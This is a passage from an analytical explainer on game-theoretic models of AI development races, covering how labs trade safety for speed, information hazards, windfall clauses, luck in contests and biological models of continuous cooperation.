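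The two-level game can also err in the other direction, by predicting too little safety. At C = 1, two labs at a safety level of 0.8 stay there in the two-level game, because a lab that moved alone to full safety would lose too many races. If the labs can choose any level, either would gain by moving up to 0.85, the other would respond by moving up as well, and the only equilibrium is full safety.

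### Where the world of Trust comes from

The same comparison settles most of what the last section left open about *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* The paper attributes its world of Trust, in which both states pause or both race, partly to the disaster cost. The rearranged payoff shows that the cost cannot be responsible on its own, because lower enmity would have the same effect. Luck is not necessary either. As decisiveness grows without limit and luck disappears, the paper's formulas still put two equal states with the highest enmity in the world of Trust at every disaster cost above about 2.3.

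For equal states, the two-level choice produces Trust, and letting them choose any level of safety removes it. Emery and colleagues proved that when two players know each other's capabilities, their game has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium at every positive value of m. Their model has no disaster cost, but the result carries over because that cost works like a reduction in enmity.

The difference is large at the paper's own settings. With a decisiveness of 10 and the highest enmity, the formula for s* gives a safety level of 0.2 when C is 0, about 0.52 when C is 1.6, and 1 once C reaches 4. In the two-level model, racing states never go below 0.85, and they may keep racing until C is about 8.9. Fixing the lower level at 0.85 makes races much safer than they would be if states could choose any safety level. It also makes trust necessary when C is between 4 and 8.9, where states with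 a free choice would take full precautions without it.

Subversion, the other world that the paper adds, does not depend on the two-level choice in the same way. In the earlier case, with a 90 per cent advantage for the leader and a disaster cost of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. If both can choose any safety level, the leader settles at about 0.80 and the laggard at about 0.67. When the disaster cost is 3, the leader takes full precautions and the laggard chooses about 0.89. The leader is still more careful, because it has more victories that a disaster could spoil, but the two now differ only in degree.

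If governments really are limited to coarse policies and none can choose a safety level of 0.92, the unravelling that begins at that level never starts, and Trust is a real possibility. But this defence of the two levels works only if governments have no third option. If the third policy that the paper proposes is a safety level of 0.95, the paper's formulas for equal states make that policy rational in more cases than the paper predicts. Both states choosing 0.95 is an equilibrium at every disaster cost from about 2.0 to 5.2, though for much of that range it is not the only one.

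### Continuous cooperation in biology

Biologists faced a similar question before AI researchers did. They used the prisoner's dilemma to study why organisms help each other, and then asked what happens when an organism can help a little or a lot. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) reviews the answers.

In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, an individual that invests x pays a cost K(x) and provides a benefit B(x) to its partner. If the partner invests y, the individual's payoff is

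B(y) − K(x).

In a well-mixed population, allowing intermediate choices doesn't change the outcome of the continuous prisoner's dilemma. The investment never benefits the investor, so individuals that invest less always do better, and investment evolves to zero. This holds for any payoff curves in which a larger investment leaves the investor worse off. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that allowing only two amounts turns the game back into the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

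The race in the worked example differs from this game because a lab's precautions also protect the lab itself. If it wins, it is the one whose AI might cause the disaster. In that respect the race is closer to the snowdrift game, whose name comes from two drivers stuck on either side of a drift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than never get home. In the continuous version, both players benefit from their total investment, and the payoff is

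B(x + y) − K(x).

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, studied how investment evolves in this game. They found that a population in which everyone starts with the same level of investment often splits into individuals who invest heavily and others who invest very little. This split produces the cooperators and defectors that most two-choice models assume from the start.

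Whether the split happens depends on the curves. Hauert (2004), in *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, gives the conditions for the simplest interesting case, in which both curves are quadratic:

B(z) = b₂z² + b₁z and K(x) = c₂x² + c₁x.

The pressure to invest more balances the pressure to invest less at

x* = (c₁ − b₁)/(4b₂ − 2c₂).

A population moves towards this point if 2b₂ is less than c₂, and away from it if 2b₂ is greater. Once there, it stays if b₂ is less than c₂ and splits if b₂ is greater. The following three games, with numbers from Doebeli and Hauert, all have their balance point at 0.6.

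| b₂ | b₁ | c₂ | c₁ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 4.6 | Everyone settles at 0.6 |
| −1.4 | 6 | −1.6 | 4.56 | The population reaches 0.6, then splits into 0 and 1 |
| −0.5 | 3.4 | −1.5 | 4 | Everyone ends at 0 or everyone at 1, depending on the start |

In the game where everyone settles at an investment of 0.6, they would all earn the most if everyone invested 0.94. As in the race, the stable level is well below the one that is best for the group. In games without a balance point, investment may fall to zero, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or rise to the maximum.

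The population that settles and the one that splits differ in the shape of an individual's payoff around 0.6. If the payoff has a peak there, individuals who invest more or less than the others do worse, but if it has a trough, they do better and keep moving until they reach the ends of the range. In the race, the payoff has a peak at 0.5 when the rival is also at 0.5. A lab that moves to 0.4 or 0.6 gets about 0.24 rather than 0.25, so the worked example gives no reason to expect equal labs to split into one careful and one reckless.

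These evolutionary results assume that investment changes in small steps, which may be more realistic for yeast cells than for companies. In the game where everyone ends at 0 or 1, a population at full investment stays there because any small cut makes an individual worse off. But an individual that cut its investment to zero would get 2.9 instead of 2.3, and a lab that can change its policy overnight could make that cut. So a test of whether a safety level is stable among labs has to include large cuts as well as small ones.

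### Cheating by degrees

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with continuous choices, a player can cheat less obviously than by defecting outright if it invests slightly less than its partner did. Doebeli and Hauert describe several attempts to deal with this. When players invest a fixed amount plus a proportion of their partner's last investment, cooperation can build up gradually, but generous players eventually become easy to exploit and the population cycles between cooperation and defection. Strategies that start low and raise their investment after each cooperative response also erode over time.

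Killingback and Doebeli (2002), in *The continuous prisoner's dilemma and the evolution of cooperation*, had more success with players who respond to their own last payoff, investing more after a round in which they did well. Cooperation can then evolve from almost nothing and persist if the first small investments produce large enough benefits. Other rules are less robust. In *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a generous strategy earns the most possible against itself, but uncooperative strategies can always invade.

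Labs have trouble telling a small cut in safety from ordinary variation. A lab that stops testing altogether has plainly defected, but one that tests for twelve days after its rival tested for fourteen may have defected slightly, or it may have had less to test.

### When two choices are enough

Letting players choose intermediate levels of safety adds nothing if a player's best choice is always at one end of the range. This happens when the payoff is linear in the player's own choice, so that each extra unit of safety brings the same gain or loss. The player then chooses maximum safety if each unit brings a gain and zero safety if each unit brings a loss.

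Some continuous versions of the prisoner's dilemma have this property by construction. *Modeling Prejudice and Its Effect on Societal Prosperity* (2021) lets players choose any level of cooperation from 0 to 1 and draws straight lines between the four payoffs of the ordinary game. A player who cooperates at level c, with a partner at level d, gets

cd × R + c(1 − d) × S + (1 − c)d × T + (1 − c)(1 − d) × D.

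R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, D for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. Each extra unit of cooperation changes the player's payoff by

d × (R − T) + (1 − d) × (S − D).

In a prisoner's dilemma, T exceeds R and D exceeds S, so both terms are negative or zero, and full defection is the best response to every d. For the stag hunt from the first section, where the payoffs are 4, 3, 3 and 0, the same formula gives 4d − 3. A lab then does best with full safety if its rival's level is above 0.75, and with none if it is below. The stag hunt's two original equilibria remain, and the only new equilibrium is for both labs to choose exactly 0.75. Each lab is indifferent at that point, but any small change by its rival makes either full safety or none its best choice.

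That equilibrium already exists in the two-choice game if players can choose at random. When payoffs are linear, a lab that is safe with probability 0.75 has the same expected payoffs as one that is three-quarters safe. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025) draws on this connection between random and continuous choices. The connection does not extend to the race in the worked example, where a lab that tosses a coin to decide between full safety and none does not have the same expected payoffs as one that always chooses 0.5.

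In a public goods game, letting players contribute any amount, rather than all or nothing, does not change what the theory predicts. In the version Doebeli and Hauert describe, each of six players has 10 dollars and may put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. A player who wants as much money as possible therefore contributes nothing, although everyone would have 30 dollars if all gave everything. People in such experiments often do contribute, which is a reason to doubt that they only want as much money as possible.

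A payoff that curves upwards also drives players to the ends of the range. In the snowdrift population that splits, for example, members end up investing either 0 or 1, and the four payoffs at those levels are enough to calculate that about 59 per cent of them will invest 1. A model with only those two choices would have reached the same final state.

The four payoffs alone cannot show which case applies, because many curves pass through the same four points. A modeller can join them with straight lines or, as in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015), with quadratic curves. The results also depend on the structure of the population. In *A study on how Continuous and Mixed strategies differently enhance network reciprocity*, Kokubo, Tanimoto and Hagishima simulated prisoner's dilemmas between neighbours on networks. They found that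 the equilibria differed considerably depending on whether players had two choices, continuous choices or random ones, even though all three versions lead to full defection when everyone meets everyone.

An AI lab's best level of safety depends on whether the returns to precaution and to speed level off. In the worked example they do, because each cut in safety makes the next one less worthwhile. Gan also assumes diminishing returns to research. If a lab halves the share of its computing power that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, the final stretch of development takes 22.1 months instead of 18. Since a lab must give up a lot for the last small gains in speed, it has reason to choose a middle level of safety. The choice would be different for a safeguard that works only when complete. Half of a containment system might slow a lab down without protecting anyone, in which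 case the lab would do best to finish it or not start.

Even when labs can choose any level of safety, there may be more than one equilibrium for other reasons. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment and find that racing and pacing are both equilibria when the risk is intermediate. Their firms can see and respond to each other's progress, whereas the labs in the worked example choose only once.

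## How much safety is lost when the best-performing lab always wins?

In the worked example, a lab that cut its safety by 0.01 gained only about one percentage point in its chance of winning, because luck also helped decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues leave out that kind of luck. In their model, the lab with the best performance always wins, however narrow its lead, and the winner is uncertain only to the extent that the labs don't know their own or each other's capabilities.

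### A race without luck

Each of n labs has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s. The lab with the highest x − s wins. The chance of disaster and the payoffs are the same as before, so a lab gets 1 − e when a rival wins safely.

A higher µ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking, because dropping every precaution then compensates for a smaller part of the range of capabilities.

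Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, in which labs know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. They justified the first case, where a lab doesn't know even its own capability, by arguing in 2013 that developers knew their resources, such as staff and budget, but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it, so they could not tell how fast they would get there.

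### When nobody knows any capability

Because nothing distinguishes the labs, all n choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one lab cuts its safety by a very small amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. This increase does not depend on the number of labs, because a lab with more rivals is near the front less often, but its rivals are closer to it when it is. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth e × s, so the cut gains the lab d × e × s/µ.

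The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the lab would have won anyway, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ/(e n).

If this is greater than 1, the labs take full precautions. Extra competitors reduce safety because each lab wins less often and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous, while cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

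### When each lab knows only its own

A lab that knows it is capable has more reason to be careful, since it will probably win and its own precautions will then determine the outcome. This suggests an equilibrium in which each lab's safety is a fixed fraction of its capability, s = ax. The most capable lab then always wins, so a lab of capability x wins with probability (x/µ)^(n − 1), the probability that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

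If safety rises with capability, performances lie closer together than capabilities do. They are (1 − a)x instead of x. A cut of d therefore carries a lab past rivals whose capability is higher by up to d/(1 − a), and its chance of winning rises by

(n − 1) × x^(n − 2)/µ^(n − 1) × d/(1 − a).

Each extra win is again worth e × s, and the cut costs d × (x/µ)^(n − 1) in added danger. Setting the two equal, almost everything cancels, and a is 1/(en − e + 1). The equilibrium is

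s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. For two labs with an enmity of 1, safety is half of capability. The crowding explains why this is more dangerous than complete ignorance. Weak labs skimp and close up on the strong ones, so a cut of a given size overtakes twice as many rivals as it would if all labs were equally careful.

### When everyone knows everything

With all capabilities public, only the gap between the top two labs matters. Call it Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the second lab to overtake, and it can go as far as

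s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least e.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. To tie, the second lab would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3. Winning at that level would give it an expected payoff of 0.3, the same as the (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 it expects if the leader wins. The second lab is therefore indifferent, but if the leader were any more careful, the second lab would gain by undercutting it.

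The second lab's performance has to be 0.3, because otherwise the leader could take more precautions and still win, but this means the two labs tie. If a coin toss settled ties, the leader would want to be very slightly less careful to win outright. It would have no best choice, though, because however small the cut in safety, a smaller one would also win. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the more capable lab win ties.

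The same problem arises in price competition between two firms with unequal costs, where the lower-cost firm is supposed to charge exactly its rival's cost. Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, showed that this doesn't require a special rule for ties. The higher-cost firm can choose its price at random from a narrow band just above its own cost. The firms then almost never tie, but the lower-cost firm would risk losing the whole market if it charged more. In the race, the second lab can choose its safety level at random from a narrow band just above 0.3, and the leader's 0.6 is then a best response even if ties are decided by a coin toss.

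The formula also gives the safest of several equilibria. With the same numbers, and ties going to the leader, another equilibrium has the leader at 0.4 and the second lab at 0.1. The leader can't take more care without losing, and the second lab prefers losing to winning at such a low level of safety. But the second lab never does better by choosing 0.1 than by choosing 0.3, and it does worse whenever the leader is more careful than expected. Blume rules out the corresponding prices for this reason.

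When two labs are exactly equal, Δ is 0, and safety is 0 at any enmity above 0. Suppose both chose 0.9, with an enmity of 1. Each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.45. If one lab went down to 0.899, it would win every time and get 0.899. The same incentive exists at every level above zero, so the labs keep cutting until safety reaches zero. The two equal labs in the worked example stopped at 0.5 because a small cut from there would have improved a lab's chances only slightly. Their safety level, s* = 2/(e m), also falls to zero as decisiveness grows without limit.

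Parity is an extreme case, though. When enmity is low, even a small lead allows the leader to take substantial precautions. If enmity is 0.1, a leader who is ahead by 0.05 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one ahead by 0.1 takes full precautions.

### How likely is a disaster?

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the labs might have. Among n labs, the average top capability is nµ/(n + 1), and the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is too low for any lab to reach full safety, putting these averages into the formulas for s gives the winner's expected safety.

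| What labs know | Chance of disaster at low µ | Chance of disaster at higher µ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] |
| Everybody's | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n + 1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] |

The next table applies these formulas to two and five labs.

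| Labs | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The model's best-known result is that, in every row, labs are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that knowing more does harm. For example, two labs with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1 would take full precautions if they knew nothing, but they run a 42 per cent risk once everyone's capabilities are public.

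Labs that know only their own capability can be more or less safe than labs that know everybody's, depending on µ and enmity. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 1, a lab that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if it is at least 2. With two such labs, there is danger only when both have capabilities below 2, which happens 25 per cent of the time. When capabilities are public, there is danger whenever the gap between the two labs is less than 1, which happens 44 per cent of the time. As µ grows, it becomes very unlikely that all the labs are weak, but the chance of a close race falls more slowly.

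At low µ and low enmity the order reverses, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as in the table's rows for an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1. The formulas show that public knowledge is never more dangerous when µ is below the enmity e, and that the two are equally dangerous in that range when enmity is 1. For two labs with an enmity of 0.5, the order switches when µ is about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that labs share what they know about their capabilities when enmity and µ are low, and keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

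This advice concerns information about capability. The model leaves out information about conduct because the labs choose once and at the same time, so they cannot observe and respond to their rivals, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. In their own model, two firms can see each other stop, and prompt news of a stop limits how far they push a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues also dispute the result about capability for races in which luck plays a part.

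In the model, lowering enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero, whatever the labs know. How much it helps depends on both µ and what the labs know. With two labs and a µ of 1, halving enmity cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero if neither lab knows any capabilities, but only from 67 to 56 per cent if each knows its own. At a µ of 4, two labs that know no capabilities are already safe, and halving enmity helps most when all capabilities are public, reducing the risk from 23 to 12 per cent.

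More labs usually mean more danger, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging labs to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It likewise finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms raises the risk.

Adding labs reduces the risk only if µ is high and each lab knows just its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two labs to five reduces the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent when µ is 4, and from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent when µ is 6. Each lab is less careful at any given capability when there are five, but only weak labs take risks, and the best of five is seldom weak. With an enmity of 1, µ has to exceed about 7.3 before five labs are safer than two. At that point, dropping every precaution would close a capability gap of less than a seventh of the full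 range, so this is weak support for breaking up labs. Armstrong and colleagues consider dividing them useful only in very specific situations.

### Who pays for a cut in safety?

Economists often describe a research race as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize but everyone pays their bid. The bids stand for money and effort. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out all the equilibria of this game. None is in pure strategies, so at least some bidders must choose their bids at random.

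Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100 to each. The higher bid wins, but both firms pay what they bid. If both bid 60, either would rather bid 61. The bidding climbs until one of them offers nearly 100, and then the other does better to bid nothing. But the first could beat a bid of zero with a much lower bid, so it comes down and the climb begins again. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. Together they spend 100 on average, so neither expects any profit.

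If the prize is worth 100 to one firm and 60 to the other, the stronger firm bids at random between 0 and 60 and expects a profit of 40. The weaker firm bids nothing 40 per cent of the time and expects no profit. A third firm that valued the prize at 50 would never bid. Baye and colleagues note that differences in value can also represent differences in ability, so an all-pay race between unequal developers tends to have few serious entrants.

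In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, cutting precautions does no harm to a lab that loses, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When enmity is 1, the race is an ordinary sealed-bid auction in which only the winner pays. A lab's capability corresponds to the item's value to the bidder, its performance to the bid, and its safety level to the winner's profit. A lab with capability 0.8 that wins with a performance of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.3, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Labs give up nothing by entering this race, so a weak lab has no reason to drop out.

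The difference also explains why equal labs have a pure-strategy equilibrium at zero safety instead of choosing at random. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2009), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, study two-player contests in which one player's bid can directly affect the other's payoff. This happens here whenever enmity is below 1, because the loser also suffers from the winner's lack of care. If a lab's bid is the amount of safety it gives up, their formula for the symmetric pure equilibrium of two equal labs gives a bid of e/e = 1, so both labs give up all safety.

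If cutting safety hurt a lab whether it won or lost, some safety would remain even between equally capable labs. Suppose two equal labs have an enmity of 1, and each loses as much value as the safety it gives up, perhaps through lost customers or staff. This is an all-pay auction for a prize worth 1. Each lab gives up a random amount of safety between 0 and 1. The larger amount is 2/3 on average, so the winner's average safety is 1/3. When only the winner bears the loss, a losing lab can put pressure on the leader by cutting safety without hurting itself, which is one reason such races are so dangerous when labs are close.

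Real developers lose the money they spend on computing power whoever wins, as in an all-pay auction, but some of the harm from weak precautions falls on a lab only if it deploys the AI. The all-pay model is therefore more useful for predicting who enters and how much they spend, while the model of Armstrong and colleagues is more useful for predicting how careful the entrants are.

### Sharing the prize

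In every version of this model, safety depends on enmity, which suggests changing what a lab loses when a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies one way to do this, a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. The paper adds this promise to the version of the race with public capabilities.

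Call the pledged share τ. The labs may not value the good causes as highly as their own profits, so let w stand for how bad they consider a donation compared with keeping the money, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as enmity. A safe winner now gets 1 − τw, and a loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w). What governs the labs' choices is the gap between these two as a share of the winner's payoff, and that gap is

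e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

This number replaces enmity in the formula for the leader's safety. The labs value a donation equally no matter who makes it, so they have reason to race only for the part of the prize that the winner keeps.

Suppose enmity is 0.5, w is 0.4, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a pledge, the leader's safety level and expected payoff are both 0.4. If all the labs pledge half of any windfall, effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.64. A pledge of about 71 per cent is just enough for full safety. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.71 instead of 0.4, although it gives most of the prize away, and the second lab's is 0.57 instead of 0.2.

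A lab can end up better off by giving away more because its safety level responds so strongly to effective enmity. But a leader that would have taken full precautions anyway gains nothing from the clause and would rather not sign.

Labs may also sign before they know who leads. In that case only a pledge of the whole windfall guarantees full safety, because any smaller pledge would fail if the race turned out to be very close. Two labs with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2 would prefer even the full pledge to no clause if w is at most about 0.42. With five labs the limit rises to about 0.67. That is above their enmity, so they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win and keep the money than win and give it away themselves. A five-lab race without a clause is so dangerous that avoiding a disaster is worth more to them than the money.

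These comparisons are between a clause that every lab signs and no clause. If the clause could take effect without every lab, one lab could let its rivals sign and benefit from the weaker competition without pledging anything. Bova and colleagues therefore propose that the clause take effect only once all competitors have joined.

Enforcement is harder because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. In the example with a lead of 0.2, suppose every lab thinks the 71 per cent pledge has only an even chance of being honoured, whichever lab wins. The pledge then affects their choices only as much as a guaranteed pledge of half that size would, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to about 0.53 instead of to 1.

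## What difference do luck, and the losers' safety, make?

Two assumptions make the race of Armstrong and colleagues unusually harsh. The best performer always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax both. Their two states win according to the logistic rule, with decisiveness m. They also let the loser's precautions count. If state i wins, all goes well with probability

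ŝ = γ s_i + (1 − γ) s_j.

The weight γ (gamma) runs from 1, where only the winner's safety matters, down to 0.5, where both levels matter equally.

When γ is 1 and m grows without limit, this model becomes the older one. For example, if both sides know each other's capability, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give safety levels of 0.6 and 0.3, the same as in the older model.

### How luck changes the race

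Luck raises the risk by letting the laggard, which is usually less careful, win more often. But it also lowers the risk, because a small cut in safety adds less to the chance of winning, so labs in a close race cut less.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and everyone knows that one lab leads by 0.3. Without luck, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.33 and always wins, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. With luck (m = 4), the leader chooses 0.68 and the laggard 0.48. The laggard now wins 40 per cent of the time, yet the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If the lead is 1 instead, luck raises the chance of disaster. Without luck, the leader takes full precautions and wins, so there is no danger. With m = 4, the leader still takes full precautions, but the laggard chooses 0.40 and wins 17 per cent of the time, so the chance of disaster is 10 per cent.

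Averaged over all the capabilities labs might have, the first effect of luck is usually smaller than the second, and risk rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this both when labs know nobody's capability and when each lab knows only its own, except where the risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when m is very large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of that case, risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

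The case where nobody knows any capability has an explicit solution. For two labs with capabilities anywhere from 0 to µ, the formula works out as

s* = µ / (2e × [2 ln((1 + exp(mµ))/2)/(mµ) − 1]),

with a maximum of 1. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main simulation, labs take full precautions until m reaches about 4.8. Their safety level is 0.89 when m is 10, and it approaches 0.8 as luck disappears.

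### Is it safer to know a rival's capability?

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities could be more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that this holds only in decisive races. In their main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

They attribute the danger under public knowledge mostly to labs that find out they are close in capability. When luck matters more, these labs cut safety much less, because a small cut no longer decides the race between them. Labs that know only their own capability never learn that they are far ahead or hopelessly behind, so they all keep some reason to cut corners, even when luck matters a lot.

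The comparison depends on the formula for private knowledge, which fails a simple check. If µ is close to zero, all labs have practically the same capability and know it, so the formulas for no knowledge, private knowledge and public knowledge should give the same safety level. With an enmity of 1 and m at 4, the formulas for no knowledge and public knowledge both give 0.5, but the private formula gives 0.35. The error comes from a step of the proof in Emery and colleagues' draft that makes a rival's safety depend on its luck as well as its capability, although luck arrives only after the labs have chosen their safety levels.

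The table shows how much this matters when µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. The column headed "solved directly" is an original, approximate calculation that applies the logistic rule to labs that know only their own capability.

| Decisiveness, m | Nobody's capability known | Only own known, published formula | Only own known, solved directly | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
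| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the published formula, whether private or public knowledge is safer changes between the first two rows. In the direct solution, private knowledge is safer in both rows, and the two are equally safe when there is no luck. At these settings, the switch at m = 6 therefore appears to come from the formula rather than from luck. Public knowledge can still be safer when µ and enmity are low, as in the model without luck.

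Ignorance of all capabilities is the safest condition in every row. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. The draft compares it with public knowledge using only charts of selected values, which make the result likely but do not prove it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise disclosing capabilities while a technology is new and progress uncertain, and keeping them private once the race becomes decisive. Their historical examples come mostly from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues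 argue that accurate information might have prevented this buildup. They cite Sputnik as an example of the opposite danger, because the launch publicly revealed a close race and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

These cases show that states react to what they believe about their rivals. They are weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is not the same as taking fewer precautions with each one. The missile case also involved a false boast, whereas nobody misleads the labs in the model, though they may lack information.

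Decisiveness can change during a race. It was still low for the atomic bomb in 1939 and 1940, when American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast the remaining work accurately, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4 per cent of American GDP. For AI, Emery and colleagues expect high decisiveness if developers can reach transformative AI by training known algorithms with more computing power, and low decisiveness if they still need an unknown idea. Labs' beliefs about m matter as much as its true value, so exaggerated claims that progress is certain could lead labs to cut safety.

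### Why the logistic rule?

Economists more often use a ratio rule than the logistic one. In the version named after Gordon Tullock, a contestant who spends a against a rival who spends b wins with probability

a^m / (a^m + b^m).

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, derived both rules from a few general requirements. A key requirement is that the odds between two contestants must not depend on what a third one does. The ratio rule follows if multiplying all efforts by the same number also leaves each contestant's chance of winning unchanged, and the logistic rule follows if adding the same amount to all efforts does so instead.

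In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe another way to derive the two rules, based on how luck works. Luck that adds a random amount to each contestant's effort gives the logistic rule, and luck that multiplies each effort by a random amount gives the ratio rule, provided the random amounts follow a particular distribution in each case. For AI, the question is whether a breakthrough gives every lab a similar boost or gives a bigger boost to labs that are already putting in more effort.

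Hirshleifer objected that peace can never be an equilibrium under the ratio rule, because if neither side spends anything, either can take the whole prize by spending a tiny amount. Under the logistic rule, a tiny amount makes only a tiny difference. With a prize worth 100 to each side and a decisiveness of 0.04, neither side gains by spending, so both spend nothing and each expects 50. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and wins 93 per cent of the time, while the second does best to spend nothing and keep its 7 per cent chance. Hirshleifer thought that the ratio rule suited idealised battles, with open ground and full information, and that the logistic rule suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

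In an AI race, the counterpart of peace is full safety at both labs. Suppose a lab's effort is the amount of safety it gives up. Under the ratio rule, two fully safe labs could not stay that way at any enmity above zero, because a lab that gave up a sliver of safety would be certain to win. The equilibrium for equal labs would be

s* = 2/(2 + e m),

which is always below 1, whereas the logistic formula, 2/(e m), reaches full safety when e × m is 2 or less. But a fully careful lab still has researchers and computers and still makes progress, so it is odd to count its effort as zero. That is a good reason to prefer the logistic rule here. Emery-Xu and colleagues give another, which is that fear of a rival catching up drove decisions in both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme, so the size of the gap seems to matter.

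### More luck and more contestants

In an ordinary contest, everyone pays for their effort whether they win or lose. Under the ratio rule, n equal contestants for a prize V each spend

m × V × (n − 1)/n²

as long as m is not too high. With a prize of 100 and m at 1, two contestants spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and five spend 16 each, or 80 in total. More luck, meaning a lower m, reduces spending. More rivals discourage each contestant but raise the total.

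Extra rivals have a different effect on a race in which only the winner pays for its lack of care. For n equal labs under the logistic rule, the equilibrium is

s* = n/(e m (n − 1)).

In the worked example, where m is 4 and enmity is 1, each lab chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two labs and 0.31 when there are five. Safety falls because, as in the race without luck, a lab that wins less often has less to lose from cutting it. But with luck, safety stays above 1/(e m), or 0.25 in the example, however many labs enter. In the model without luck, where labs know nobody's capability, safety was µ/(e n) and shrank towards zero as labs joined.

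The rule that more luck reduces effort holds only for some definitions of "more luck". Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compare two patterns of random shocks, both between −1 and 1. Small shocks are the most common in the first pattern, and large ones in the second. The second has three times the variance, but two or three contestants exert the same effort under both, and four or more exert greater effort under the second. Drugov and Ryvkin show that noise reliably reduces effort if it widens the gap between every pair of percentiles of luck. The effort of two equal contestants depends on how often their luck is similar enough for a little extra effort to decide the result. An occasional huge breakthrough might therefore do less to reduce effort in a race than steady, moderate uncertainty about every project.

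Ryvkin and Drugov show in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* that adding contestants can reduce total effort if extreme luck is common enough.

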